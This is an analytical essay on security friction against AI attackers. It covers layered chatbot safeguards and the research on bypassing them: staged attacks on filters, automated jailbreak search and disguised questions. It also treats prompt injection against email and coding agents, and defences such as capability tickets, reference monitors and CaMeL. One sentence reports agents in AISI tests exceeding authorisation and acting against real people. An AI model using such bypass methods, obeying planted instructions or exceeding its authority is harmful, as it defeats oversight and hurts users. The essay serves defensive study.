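A long chain of steps adds little protection once the attacker is reliable at each step. If the 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally hard and independent, an attacker who succeeded at each one 90% of the time would finish only 3% of attacks. A success rate of 96.3% per step would raise that to 30%, and 98.9% would raise it to 70%. Doubling the chain to 64 steps would lower the 70% only to 49%, which supports Anthropic's low opinion of extra pivot hops. The calculation is rough, because the steps aren't equally hard and a model can retry a failed step. AISI doesn't penalize retries that would set off alarms in a real company.

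The model's first results were weaker evidence for existing controls than they looked. Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, ASD (2026), concluded that these controls "remain an effective friction" when organizations implement them properly. It cited the model's frequent failures in more complex networks, particularly those that connect office computers to industrial equipment, as Cooling Tower does. But AISI had reported that the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of that range, and the newer version of Mythos Preview soon completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts.

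Zero Energy is a harder test. AISI built it with help from outside specialists, gave it stronger controls, and did not plant a route for the attacker to find. The median successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The newer model costs about $11 an hour. Both costs per run are a small fraction of the $8,000 to $42,000 per success that Hutchins estimated for Mythos Preview on the much easier range, so the argument that a human attacker would be cheaper no longer looks strong.

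The result has important limits, most of which AISI states. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI was responding to alarms, and AISI had turned off one of the Windows protections for passwords and keys because it worked badly in the simulation. A setup error also let the models reach protected internal services from the start, without first taking over the outer machines, so the range can't show how much those machines would have slowed them down. It does give an example of a path that the designers believed did not exist, in a network built by experts and reviewed by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency.

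In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, says the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization, or that a model could evade a capable security team. Fifteen hours would give such a team plenty of time to act if it noticed the attack early. But Haigh also thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

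### Puzzles for machines and pseudonyms for people

Some websites try to keep programs out with CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. Attackers could already pay people to solve them, so CAPTCHAs only ever added friction, and that friction depends on the puzzles requiring human attention. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol got through four CAPTCHAs while opening accounts in one of AISI's tests. Four successes don't give a success rate without the number of failures, but a site can hardly assume any longer that whoever solved the puzzle is a person.

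Proof-of-work requires the visitor's computer to solve a calculation that takes many tries but that the site can check in a single step. For example, the computer may have to find an input that a standard scrambling function turns into a number starting with k zeros in binary. This takes 2ᵏ tries on average, whether a person, a script or an AI agent sends the request. A language model can't reason its way to the answer, so proof-of-work works much better against agents than CAPTCHAs do.

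A site that requires a calculation with each request can't charge attackers much without charging everyone else the same. If the calculation takes one second on a computer that costs $0.10 an hour to run, a million requests cost an attacker about $28. To raise the price to $0.50 a request, the site would have to set a calculation that takes five hours, and no honest visitor would wait that long for a web page. A refundable deposit would come closer to charging only abusers, if the site could recognize them.

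Pseudonyms are a less obvious case of protection by friction. Someone who writes online under an invented name for years usually mentions a town, a profession and a few events in their life. These public details are often enough to identify the writer. The writer is protected mainly because few people would bother to read all the posts and compare them with thousands of named profiles.

Suppose the writer has published 300,000 words. A person who reads 250 words a minute needs 20 hours to read them, which costs $2,000 at $100 an hour. The same text is about 400,000 tokens, so a language model can read it for $2 at an invented price of $5 per million tokens. The model can also note every clue to age, place or work, search for people who fit, and compare their writing style with the writer's. People could already do all of this, but it was worth paying for only when the writer was important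 to someone. At $2 per person, a harasser or a government could try it on every member of a forum.

Finding the right person among many candidates is harder than reading posts for clues. If a search covers a million people and wrongly matches one in 10,000 of them, it produces about 100 false matches alongside the true one. The searcher needs more evidence to choose among them, and one who doesn't look for it may harm the wrong person. The writer can't fix the weakness later the way a company patches software, because copies of old posts may survive deletion, so the reliable defense is to leave the clues out from the start.

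### What persistence cannot supply

TrustedSec, a security consultancy, disputes the idea that tireless attackers get through everything. Its *AI Offense is Not Noclip Mode*, named after a video game cheat that lets players walk through walls, argues that AI gives attackers no such power. A better prompt doesn't create a network route from one machine to another where none exists, and a perfectly written phishing message can't make a security key release a credential for the wrong site.

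TrustedSec draws the same distinction as Anthropic, but from the attacker's side, by asking whether an attacker can reach a flaw at all. The WordPress flaw was so serious because anyone on the internet could reach it in the standard program without logging in. A similar flaw in a service that only administrators can reach would be worth much less, since the attacker would first need administrator access.

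TrustedSec is more favorable to friction than Anthropic is. It lists rate limits, lock-outs and memory randomization, along with missing routes, as controls that still work. It gives no measurements for any of them, and Mythos Preview's attacks on Linux are a reason to doubt memory randomization. But TrustedSec seems right about rate limits, at least where the attacker wants one particular account.

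The company is less reassuring about how these controls work in practice. It says that hardly any organization has one continuous barrier, and that most have fifteen years of overlapping products, exceptions, forgotten systems and rules that someone switched on in one department but not in another. Agents are good at searching for gaps between controls, tedious work that a human intruder on a limited budget would have abandoned. In this view, the greatest danger of attempts that take little effort is that they reveal which of an organization's supposedly hard barriers have gaps.

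Attempts still cost money, as *Zero Trust, Zero Citations* objected, and the price depends on the model. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run of 100 million tokens on one of its ranges cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Anyone can download the last two. DeepSeek's low price helps an attacker only if the run has a chance of success, and on The Last Ones its model got less far than an older and weaker Claude model.

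On simpler tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek's model $0.28. An attacker can therefore already use the cheapest model for routine work, so friction made up of routine work loses its value first. Harder steps still require the expensive models, but even $85 is less than an hour's pay at the rate in the example above, so token prices matter mainly for attacks that take many thousands of attempts.

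Agents also waste effort on false leads. TrustedSec notes that models produce unrealistic attacks and findings that turn out to be wrong when checked, and that another person could use the same model on WordPress and find nothing. Kues had to insist that the model target a typical installation, because models tend to assume convenient conditions that no attacker would encounter.

False leads hinder an attacker less when they are easy to recognize. When Opus 4.6 reported 112 memory flaws in Firefox, Carlini and colleagues could check each one with a tool that detects memory errors, and every one was real. Similarly, an attacker can test a stolen password immediately by trying to log in. In these cases, an agent can discard its own mistakes with almost no effort. There is no such quick check when an agent tries to identify a pseudonymous writer, and a wrong answer can look as good as the right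 one. Defenders who can't prevent attempts may still be able to make success harder to recognize, which is one more reason to withhold stage feedback.

Cost also deters only someone who has decided to attack and is tracking the expense. An agent can become the adversary without a malicious operator. AISI reports that in some of its 2026 tests, agents went beyond what it had authorized and took unsuccessful actions against real people and organizations on the internet. The developer or tester pays for such attempts without having chosen to make them. A fixed spending limit would eventually stop them, but making them slightly more expensive would not.

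### Defenders with the same models

A system's owner can also run AI agents cheaply and persistently to find flaws before attackers do. ASD notes that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found in a single release of Firefox. AISI tested a copy of its own systems with several models, and each found something worth fixing. In the same exercise, AISI's basic commercial alarm system flagged none of the agents' activity, while a more advanced one flagged some of it as abnormal.

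Searching for flaws has a great advantage over adding friction, because repairing a flaw closes that path to every attacker. But the defender has to search thoroughly, since any one remaining flaw may be enough for an attacker. If a flaw turns up in one run out of 1,000 on average, the defender still has a 37% chance of missing it after 1,000 runs and about a 5% chance after 3,000. At $20 a run, as for OpenBSD, 3,000 runs would cost $60,000, which a large company can easily afford and a volunteer project usually can't.

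Repairs also take longer than discoveries, and AI models have reduced the work of finding flaws more than the work of checking and fixing them. When Carlini and colleagues published their results in April 2026, the makers of the affected software had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the potential flaws that Mythos Preview had found. One reason was that human experts had to check the serious reports before passing them on, to avoid overwhelming the software's maintainers.

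Security writer Bruce Schneier and computer scientist Barath Raghavan don't expect attackers to gain a permanent advantage. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security), they argue that the outcome will depend on how easily people can verify and repair flaws. Phones, browsers and large internet services get updates quickly, so their defenders will probably come out ahead eventually. Cars, refrigerators and industrial equipment may go years without updates, so easier searches for flaws will mostly benefit attackers.

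When nobody can repair a machine, Schneier and Raghavan recommend putting restrictive layers around it, such as a firewall that the owner keeps up to date, so that the machine can't communicate freely with the internet. The flaw remains, so the machine's safety depends on whether an attacker can find a way past the firewall.

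## Layered safeguards on language models

Developers of language models similarly put checks around a model that could help someone do harm, but they leave that ability in place.

### From request to answer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for help breaking into a hospital's network. The request first reaches the input filter, usually a smaller language model that the developer has trained to recognize dangerous requests. This filter runs before the chatbot answers, so it has to predict from the request alone what the answer would contain.

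If the request gets through, the main model reads it with the rest of the conversation. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests, so it may decline this one. If it answers anyway, an output filter checks the answer, often while the model is still writing it, and can cut it off. Some output filters read only the answer, so they can miss a harmful answer that looks innocent without the question.

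Account review comes last. Software or staff look at what a user has sent over days or weeks and ban the account if they find signs of misuse. But they often act only after the user has the answer.

All of these layers leave the harmful ability in the model. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the public versions of the models that broke into AISI's Zero Energy network have guardrails against cyberattacks. These guardrails only restrict the use of a skill that the models still have.

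Refusal training alters the model itself, but it mainly affects whether the model answers, rather than the knowledge stored in it. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says that basic techniques can cheaply remove refusals from models that anyone can download. It also says that the answers AISI obtained with jailbreaks, which are methods of getting past safeguards, were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

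Some jailbreaks make the model's answers worse. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4 difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model got 74.2% right when they asked normally, but only 49% and 32.3% when they disguised the questions and answers in two ways that attackers had used to get past filters. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the second disguise left the model doing little better than guessing.

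Filters can therefore make the answers an attacker gets less accurate, as well as slow the attacker down. The two disguises had such different effects, however, that Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find others that reduce accuracy less. If a disguise didn't reduce accuracy at all, only removing the knowledge from the model would protect against it.

### Attacking one layer at a time

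In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) tested how well such a pipeline resists an attacker who works on its layers separately. Most of the researchers are at FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI security, or at AISI, which funded the study.

They built their own pipeline from models that anyone can download, with Qwen3-14B as the main model. For both the input and output filters, they gave Gemma 2, a smaller Google model, written instructions and a few examples. This simple filter did better overall than several models that others had trained specifically as filters, including one Google had made from the same Gemma model.

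McKenzie and colleagues set the filters so strictly that the pipeline refused 15% of the harmless requests in a test set. They call this rate impractically high for most uses, and chose it partly to make the comparison between filters fair. It also made the defense stronger than it would be at a refusal rate a commercial developer could realistically accept.

The harmful requests came from ClearHarm, a set of requests with no innocent use. An attack counted as a success only if another model, acting as judge, gave the answer the highest grade for harmfulness. McKenzie and colleagues tried the best ordinary attack, which rewords each request persuasively, 40 times per request, and it succeeded on 0% of the requests.

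They then looked for a way past each layer in turn and combined the results into one attack, which succeeded on 71% of the same requests with the filters and their settings unchanged. The search took 507 hours on an H100, a processor commonly used for AI, or about $1,500 at an assumed price of $3 an hour.

Working in stages explains only part of the gap between 0% and 71%, because the staged attack also used an automated search designed to defeat the filters, while the ordinary attack did not adapt to them. The 71% is also the highest result among the four combinations that McKenzie and colleagues tried in full. Still, a developer who had tested this pipeline only with ordinary attacks would have measured perfect protection.

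The staged attack depends on stage feedback, which shows the attacker which layer blocked a request. Without it, the attacker can't tell whether a change failed to get past the input filter or got past it and was blocked by the next layer. Claude Opus 4's programming interface revealed which layer had blocked a request, and users of GPT-5 could infer it from a series of requests. As with the Wi-Fi PIN, this feedback lets an attacker replace one enormous search with several manageable ones. McKenzie and colleagues report that they also found weaknesses in both commercial systems by attacking their components.

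They then tried an attack that didn't need this feedback. They developed it on their own pipeline, whose filters used a different model and simpler instructions, and then ran it on the original target. It succeeded on 33% of the requests and took only 15 hours of computing, or about $45 at the same hourly rate.

The 33% comes with two qualifications. To save time, McKenzie and colleagues picked the most promising candidates by testing them against the target's individual filters, which an outsider couldn't do. They believe an attacker could test against the whole pipeline instead, but they didn't show this. The attack would also have failed against an output filter that reads the answer as the model writes it, as many commercial filters do.

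### Hiding the layers

McKenzie and colleagues recommend running every check and giving the same refusal whichever one failed, which is the remedy described earlier for layered defenses in general. In a pipeline, the main model can write all the refusals, and the additional checks require little computation if few requests trigger a filter.

McKenzie and colleagues advise developers not to release their filters or closely related ones, whether as downloads or as separate moderation services, so that attackers can't practice on them elsewhere. A developer can also train its filters on private data or start from an unreleased model. They didn't measure what these changes achieve. The drop from 71% to 33% gives only a rough idea of their effect, because the two attacks also differed in other ways.

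Hiding which layer refused a request works less well if the attacker already has a reliable way past one of them. If there are only two layers, the attacker can then infer that any refusal came from the other one, however carefully the developer has disguised it. This situation seems common, since methods for getting past refusal training are much easier to find than methods for getting past a good filter.

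Their pipeline also had no account review. At the settings they report, searching for a way past the input filter would alone have required at least 327,680 checks. It would be hard to send that many suspicious queries to a commercial service unnoticed. The attack prepared elsewhere needed at most 40 tries per request on the target, so reviewers would have had much less to notice.

### Anthropic's classifiers

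The best evidence for filters comes from Anthropic, which introduced its current approach in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). A classifier is a model that sorts its input into categories, here harmful and harmless. Anthropic trains its classifiers on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written description of what it wants to allow and forbid. When a new threat appears, Anthropic can change the constitution and generate new examples.

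The original design had one classifier for requests and another for answers. The layers supported each other to some extent, because the input classifier could also block attempts to trick the output classifier. But Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic found two ways around this design. Attackers scattered a harmful request through harmless text, or got the model to word its answer so that it looked harmless without the question.

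They replaced both filters with one that reads the answer together with the question, then looked for versions that were cheaper to run. For each version, they paid people to look for a single method for getting detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted a bypass as serious if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

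| Design | Attempts | Serious bypasses | Bypasses that answered all eight | Computing cost | Queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a filter | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

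Costs are shown relative to the original design. The rows aren't perfectly comparable because the filters protected different models, and the questions and payments changed between some tests.

The second row shows that a design with more layers can be the worse one. Replacing two filters with one cut the rate of serious bypasses by about half, because the single filter evaluated the whole exchange. However, the numbers are small, and the single filter needed more computing.

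The last two designs have two stages, but these aren't layers in the usual sense. In the newest, a probe (a simple calculation on the main model's internal activity) monitors every exchange. If its score is high enough, a larger classifier also examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. An attack that keeps the probe's score low never reaches the larger classifier, so the two-stage design saves money without giving an attacker another obstacle.

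Anthropic compensates by making the probe easy to trigger, so it sends about 5.5% of all traffic to the second stage, roughly 110 times the share that the system finally refuses. The probe is also useful alongside a classifier because their mistakes overlap less than those of two classifiers do.

The 2025 version added 23% to the computing needed to run the model. The new safeguards need only 3.5% as much computing as that older design, so they would add around 1%. They refuse 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000. That figure includes correct refusals, so the share of queries wrongly refused must be lower.

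Cunningham and colleagues contrast this rate with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported in 2025. But their own rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so comparing against 0.38% may overstate how much the new design improved the rate. The probe alone also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifier did, which matters to researchers even if the average user never notices.

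### What 1,736 hours can show

The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the newest system. They found one serious bypass, which took 30 hours, and none that got answers to all eight questions.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds that the new system is harder to break than the original. At the original system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce an average of 3.7 serious bypasses. If attempts were independent, testers would find one or none about 12% of the time even if the new system were no better. The same rate would produce only about one bypass that answered all eight questions, so finding none isn't surprising. The test supports much better the claim that the new system is no worse than the original, at a small fraction of the cost.

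The same arithmetic limits what one can conclude from finding nothing. Suppose each attempt has a chance r of finding a bypass for all eight questions. The chance of finding none in 198,000 independent attempts is

(1 − r)¹⁹⁸'⁰⁰⁰,

which is about 5% when r is 1 in 66,000. So with the usual 95% confidence, the test rules out rates above 1 in 66,000 and says little about anything lower. This is a long way from the 1 in 10 billion that a stack would need to withstand ten million attempts.

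The testers worked 1,736 hours without a success, which rules out an average of less than about 580 hours per discovery. At $100 an hour, 580 hours of work costs $58,000. That would discourage most people, but it doesn't make the system impossible to break, and the estimate applies only to attackers who work the way the testers did.

An earlier result shows why this last condition matters. The third design in the table also held out against everyone in the paid program. Outside experts then got answers to all the questions, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. McKenzie and colleagues had warned that time-limited tests by people could severely overestimate a pipeline's security.

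### Attacks that adapt

Most published defenses have undergone much less testing than Anthropic's. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 of them, some meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop planted text from taking control of an AI agent. Most of their inventors had reported that attacks almost never succeeded.

The developers of the 12 defenses had usually tested them with a fixed list of known attacks, or with a general-purpose attack program and little computing power. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose an attack suited to each defense and tuned it until it worked. Against most of the defenses, more than 90% of their attacks succeeded.

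Two of the defenses try to keep an agent on its task by marking or repeating the user's instructions. A standard list of attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while an automated search adapted to them succeeded more than 95% of the time. In a contest with over 500 participants, people found 265 successful attacks on one defense and 178 on the other. A filter trained or tuned on older attacks will score well when tested on a list of them.

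The study doesn't settle whether layers work, because Nasr and colleagues tested each defense in isolation. They also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. They distinguish real cryptographic difficulty from a defense that takes an attacker "a few days of GPU time" to break. By that standard all 12 defenses are friction controls, but they did not try to measure how hard each one was to break.

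A few months later, AISI attacked filters that companies were using. Its *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from February 2026, describes a program that relies only on whether a filter blocked each attempt. The program found reusable bypasses for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and for the input filter on GPT-5. According to AISI, people had previously spent more than 3,700 hours trying to bypass Anthropic's filters and found only one fully successful attack.

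The program made about 660,000 queries to break Anthropic's filters, which cost roughly $330. Breaking GPT-5's filter took 800,000 queries and about $210. On biological misuse questions that the program had not practiced on, answers from the model behind Anthropic's filters averaged 25.5% for harmful technical detail, up from zero. Some further work on the wording raised the average to 68%.

AISI got past the main models' refusal training by adding a basic jailbreak that a person had found. It describes such jailbreaks as much easier to develop than attacks on the filters. The main models' refusals therefore added little to the total difficulty, and nearly all the protection came from a single layer, the filters.

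The $330 doesn't include most of the effort behind the attack. AISI spent months developing the method, and a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. AISI has withheld its code and some details. It also notes that Anthropic designed these filters mainly to resist less skilled attackers who can't make as many queries. AISI doesn't say which version of the filters it attacked, so the result may not apply to the newest one.

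More importantly, AISI's accounts were exempt from bans. Suppose that the filter blocks half of the 660,000 queries and the developer bans any account after 100 blocked queries. The attacker would go through 3,300 accounts. This adds $3,300 to the bill if each new account costs $1, but $1.65 million if getting past an identity check raises the cost to $500 per account.

AISI similarly thinks that improving filters that look at one exchange at a time may not be enough, and advises developers to look for suspicious patterns across many requests. Both companies have since added measures against this attack. Account review may be the slowest layer, but it seems to be the hardest for this kind of attack to get past.

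### Minutes, hours and dollars

AISI has tried to break the safeguards of leading models since 2023. By December 2025 it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, but the effort required had changed. In a test concerning biological misuse, an AISI expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a method that was already public. The same kind of test on a model released six months later took more than seven hours and a newly invented method.

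This is a fortyfold increase, but it comes from comparing two unnamed models, so it isn't the trend for a single product. AISI stresses that progress has been uneven. Some recent models still fell to basic, widely known jailbreaks. A model could be far easier to misuse for other purposes than for biology, and downloadable models remained easy to attack.

More capable models aren't necessarily better protected. A model's score on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks in a public contest. AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much work companies put into their safeguards.

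At $100 an hour, seven hours of an expert's time costs $700 and ten minutes costs $17. Neither sum would stop a serious attacker who can hire the expert. AISI points out that the figure would be much higher for a novice, who has to learn the skill first. Hours to defeat a safeguard therefore measure friction, and they mean little unless we know whose hours they are. A safety case can use such figures, but it has to convert them into the time that the attackers it covers would need.

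Automating the work also changes the conversion. AISI's program took over a search on which people had already spent thousands of hours, and each run cost a few hundred dollars. If someone published such a program, developers could no longer infer much about a model's safety from the expert hours measured beforehand.

In July 2026, FAR.AI published a comparison in dollars. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how the organization combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks and tried them all on each of four models. The tests covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. To count as universal, a jailbreak had to work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one of these areas.

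| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Cost to find one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | more than $14,200 |

The results for the last two models show that good safeguards can make publicly known methods fail. They don't show that the models are secure, because FAR.AI deliberately used basic attacks and describes its test as a floor. It reports $14,200 as a lower limit because the search failed, and someone with a new method might pay much less.

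FAR.AI also points out that an attacker whom one model refuses can try another. For any task that all four models do equally well, the attacker can choose the one that costs $58 to get past, and better safeguards on the other three don't raise that price. Those safeguards still protect capabilities that only the most capable models have. AISI considers this protection worthwhile even though cheaper models will catch up, because the delay gives society time to prepare.

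More recent figures are scarce. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report from 2026, says AISI's team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest version of ChatGPT. That is close to the seven hours in the earlier comparison, but the two figures concern different kinds of misuse, so they don't show that progress has stopped.

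None of the red-team posts that AISI listed up to 23 November 2026 updates the original comparison. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the two companies might not let AISI test their new models. AISI published the Zero Energy results in December, but those tests ran without safeguards, so they measure the models' skill, not the effort needed to get past safeguards.

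The available figures are also hard to compare. AISI measures hours of expert work, FAR.AI measures dollars, and Cunningham and colleagues count bypasses per thousand attempts, and each defines success differently. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, has begun work on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. According to Business Standard's *Explained*, the scale's first version covers attempts to get past safeguards against cyber misuse.

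### One bypass or one per question

The time it takes to find a bypass matters less than what the attacker can do with it afterwards. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, a member of AISI's red team compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe that consistently produces harmful and accurate information, so an attacker who finds one can reuse it.

Suppose a harmful project needs 90 answers, as in the earlier example of a safety case. One model has strong safeguards, but an attacker who spends 30 hours on them finds a universal jailbreak, and each answer then takes five minutes. The total is

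30 + 90 × 5/60 = 37.5 hours.

Another model takes only two hours to break, but the attacker has to find a new bypass for every question, so 90 questions take 180 hours. A test that measured the time to the first harmful answer would rank the first model as far safer, although the second would delay this attacker nearly five times as long. The ranking would be correct for someone who needs only one answer.

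Anthropic therefore had good reason to ask its testers for one method that answers all eight questions. But a bypass that answers fewer can still be dangerous. The one serious bypass of the newest system worked on six or seven of the eight, so an attacker who had it would need another way to answer only one or two. Those missing answers matter less if the attacker's project can go ahead without them or if another model would supply them.

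Bypasses that work for only one question are also harder to share. If 20 people each want the 90 answers and one of them finds a universal jailbreak, the search takes 30 hours and each person needs 7.5 hours to use it, for a total of 180 hours. If every question needs its own bypass and each person has different questions, the group needs 3,600 hours.

If a developer discovers a universal jailbreak and fixes the underlying weakness, everyone who relied on it loses access at once. AISI reports the attacks it finds to companies so they can make such fixes. When each question needs a separate bypass, there may be no single weakness to fix, but no single bypass helps an attacker much.

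Anyone who obtains an answer can still pass it on. If all 20 people want the same 90 answers, one person can spend 180 hours collecting them and give copies to the rest, and fixing the safeguards later will not recover those copies. Making attackers break the safeguards again for each question therefore works best when each attacker needs help with their own problem, such as finding out why an experiment failed. It works much less well when attackers want a standard set of instructions, which someone has to extract only once.

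## Removing tools, credentials and network paths

The safeguards around a chatbot all leave the harmful ability in the model. But an AI agent acts through tools, passwords and network connections that its owner supplies, and the owner can remove any of them without changing the model.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) uses the example of Email-Bot, an email assistant that summarizes new messages, searches old ones and sends replies. A stranger could email the user instructions for the assistant to collect the private contents of the inbox and forward them to the stranger. If the assistant obeys, the stranger gets the user's private information without having to break into the account.

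Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI model will read. It works because the model receives its user's request and the material as one stream of text, with nothing that reliably separates them. Unlike in a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker, the user here is the victim and may never see the hidden instructions.

### A filter, a question or no way out

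The company could screen incoming messages with a filter that detects planted instructions. It could make the assistant ask the user before it sends anything. Or it could remove the assistant's ability to send data outside the company.

Filters for planted instructions, like filters for harmful requests, do much better against old attacks than against new ones. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite planted text over six rounds, telling it only how often each version had worked. On an assistant built on GPT-4o-mini, a filter called PIGuard stopped every attack from a standard list, but 28% of the rewritten attacks succeeded. The filter also removed harmless text that the assistant needed, so the assistant completed 44% of ordinary tasks, down from 67%.

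PIGuard did worst when the user left the choice of action open, for example by asking the assistant to do everything on a to-do list. The rewritten attacks then succeeded in 54% of cases (13 of 24), compared with 17% when the user had spelled out the whole task. An item that an attacker adds to a to-do list looks like any other item, so a filter has little to detect.

Confirmation prompts are much more common in real products. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent systems and found that 15 ask the user to approve actions as they come up. One request to reorganize a program's login code can produce dozens of these prompts, and Wang and colleagues argue that users stop reading them. If a user reads one prompt in five and approves the rest without reading them, a malicious action has at least an 80% chance of approval.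 Asking only about messages to new outside addresses would produce far fewer prompts, and the user might read most of them.

A user who reads an approval request carefully can still wrongly approve it. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied planted text that imitates trustworthy data, such as the name of a message's sender, instead of giving orders. They tested it on three widely used coding agents, all of which asked for approval before running a command. But each agent also displayed reasons based on the false data, which made the command look justified. To spot the deception, the user would have had to check the original material, which is the work they had given to the agent.

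If the assistant has no tool or network route for sending data outside, planted text can still mislead it, but it can't send the inbox to the stranger, however many messages the stranger sends. Of the three defenses, only removal makes repeated attempts useless to the attacker.

As a result, the company loses automatic replies, though the assistant can still summarize messages and write drafts. The protection covers only the removed action. A misled assistant could still delete messages, tell the user that a supplier has changed its bank account, or put private information into a draft that the user might send without reading.

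### Least privilege, capabilities and the reference monitor

Giving a program only the permissions its job requires (least privilege) is easiest when the job stays the same. A phone app does a few fixed things, so its developer can list its permissions once, but an agent's job changes with every request.

Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a browser agent whose user asks it to comment on issue 745 in a project tracker. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box. The user then asks for a summary of the issue. The agent no longer needs to write in the comment box, but it has now read text that strangers may have written, so it is a poor judge of what its new permissions should be. Erasing its memory and working out the permissions again would be secure, but the agent would lose whatever it had learned from the first task.

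Capability-based security is a strict way to apply least privilege, in which a program can use only what it has been given. In most software, by contrast, an assistant that logs in as an employee can do whatever the employee can, including many things nobody had in mind when setting it up. Under a capability design, the assistant would receive one unforgeable ticket for reading a particular folder and another for replying to a particular conversation. An order to forward the contracts folder would fail because the assistant has no ticket for that. Hardt's approval for one payment, to one payee, before Friday, is a permission of this kind.

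OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) draws a similar distinction for companies. It warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what the agent is allowed to do there.

A reference monitor can enforce these limits by checking each action against a policy before the action happens. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper that shares several authors with Christodorescu and colleagues' study, argues that the monitor must be outside the model, that every action must pass through it, and that the agent must not be able to alter it. The researchers treat the model the way an operating system treats an unknown program, without assuming that it will behave well. If the monitor works, it blocks a forbidden action whether the cause is an attacker, a mistake or the model's own aim.

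Using a second language model as the monitor doesn't meet this standard, because planted text may mislead that model too and nobody can prove that it will always apply the policy.

For the email assistant, the mail server would be a good place for the monitor, which could read the recipient's address from the outgoing message instead of relying on the assistant's description. The server is also a good place to check incoming mail. In the attacks that Choi and colleagues studied, the model inferred a false sender from the text, but the mail system's record was correct. A rule that the assistant may act only on messages from managers is therefore much stronger if the mail server applies it before the model reads anything.

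### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

Removing the send function makes the assistant much less useful. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, leaves the function in place and tries to keep outside text from controlling it.

Suppose the user asks the assistant to send the printing firm's latest invoice to Dana in accounts. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

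1. A language model that sees only the user's request writes a plan in the form of a short program. The program finds the firm's latest message, extracts the invoice, looks up Dana's address in the company directory and sends her the invoice.
2. A second language model reads the message and returns the invoice. This model has no tools, so it can't send or delete anything.
3. An ordinary program, the interpreter, carries out the plan and labels each value with its origin. The invoice came from an outside email, and Dana's address came from the directory.
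4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. The policy might say that attachments may go only to addresses that came from the user or the directory.

If the message contains an order to forward the company's contracts, the second model may follow it, but it can only return a wrong value. The plan has no step that forwards contracts, and the message can't add one because the first model never reads it. If the plan had taken the recipient's address from the message, the address's label would show its source and the interpreter would block the send.

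The design therefore guarantees that outside text can't add steps to this plan. It also guarantees that values from outside can't go where the policy forbids them, provided the policy is complete and the labels stay attached. It doesn't guarantee that the values are correct, so Dana may still receive a false invoice.

Choi and colleagues tested these parts separately on an agent built on GPT-5.2. They used 108 attacks with text that imitates trustworthy data:

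| Version | What it includes | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No added defense | One model reads and acts | 49.1% |
| CaMeL, no policy | Separate planning and reading models | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal | Labels and a policy as well | 23.1% |
| CaMeL, strict | Labels for indirect influence as well | 0% |

Separating the two models stopped about half of the attacks that had worked before. The labels added very little further protection, because the software dropped them whenever the reading model extracted a value. Choi and colleagues reported this mistake to CaMeL's developers.

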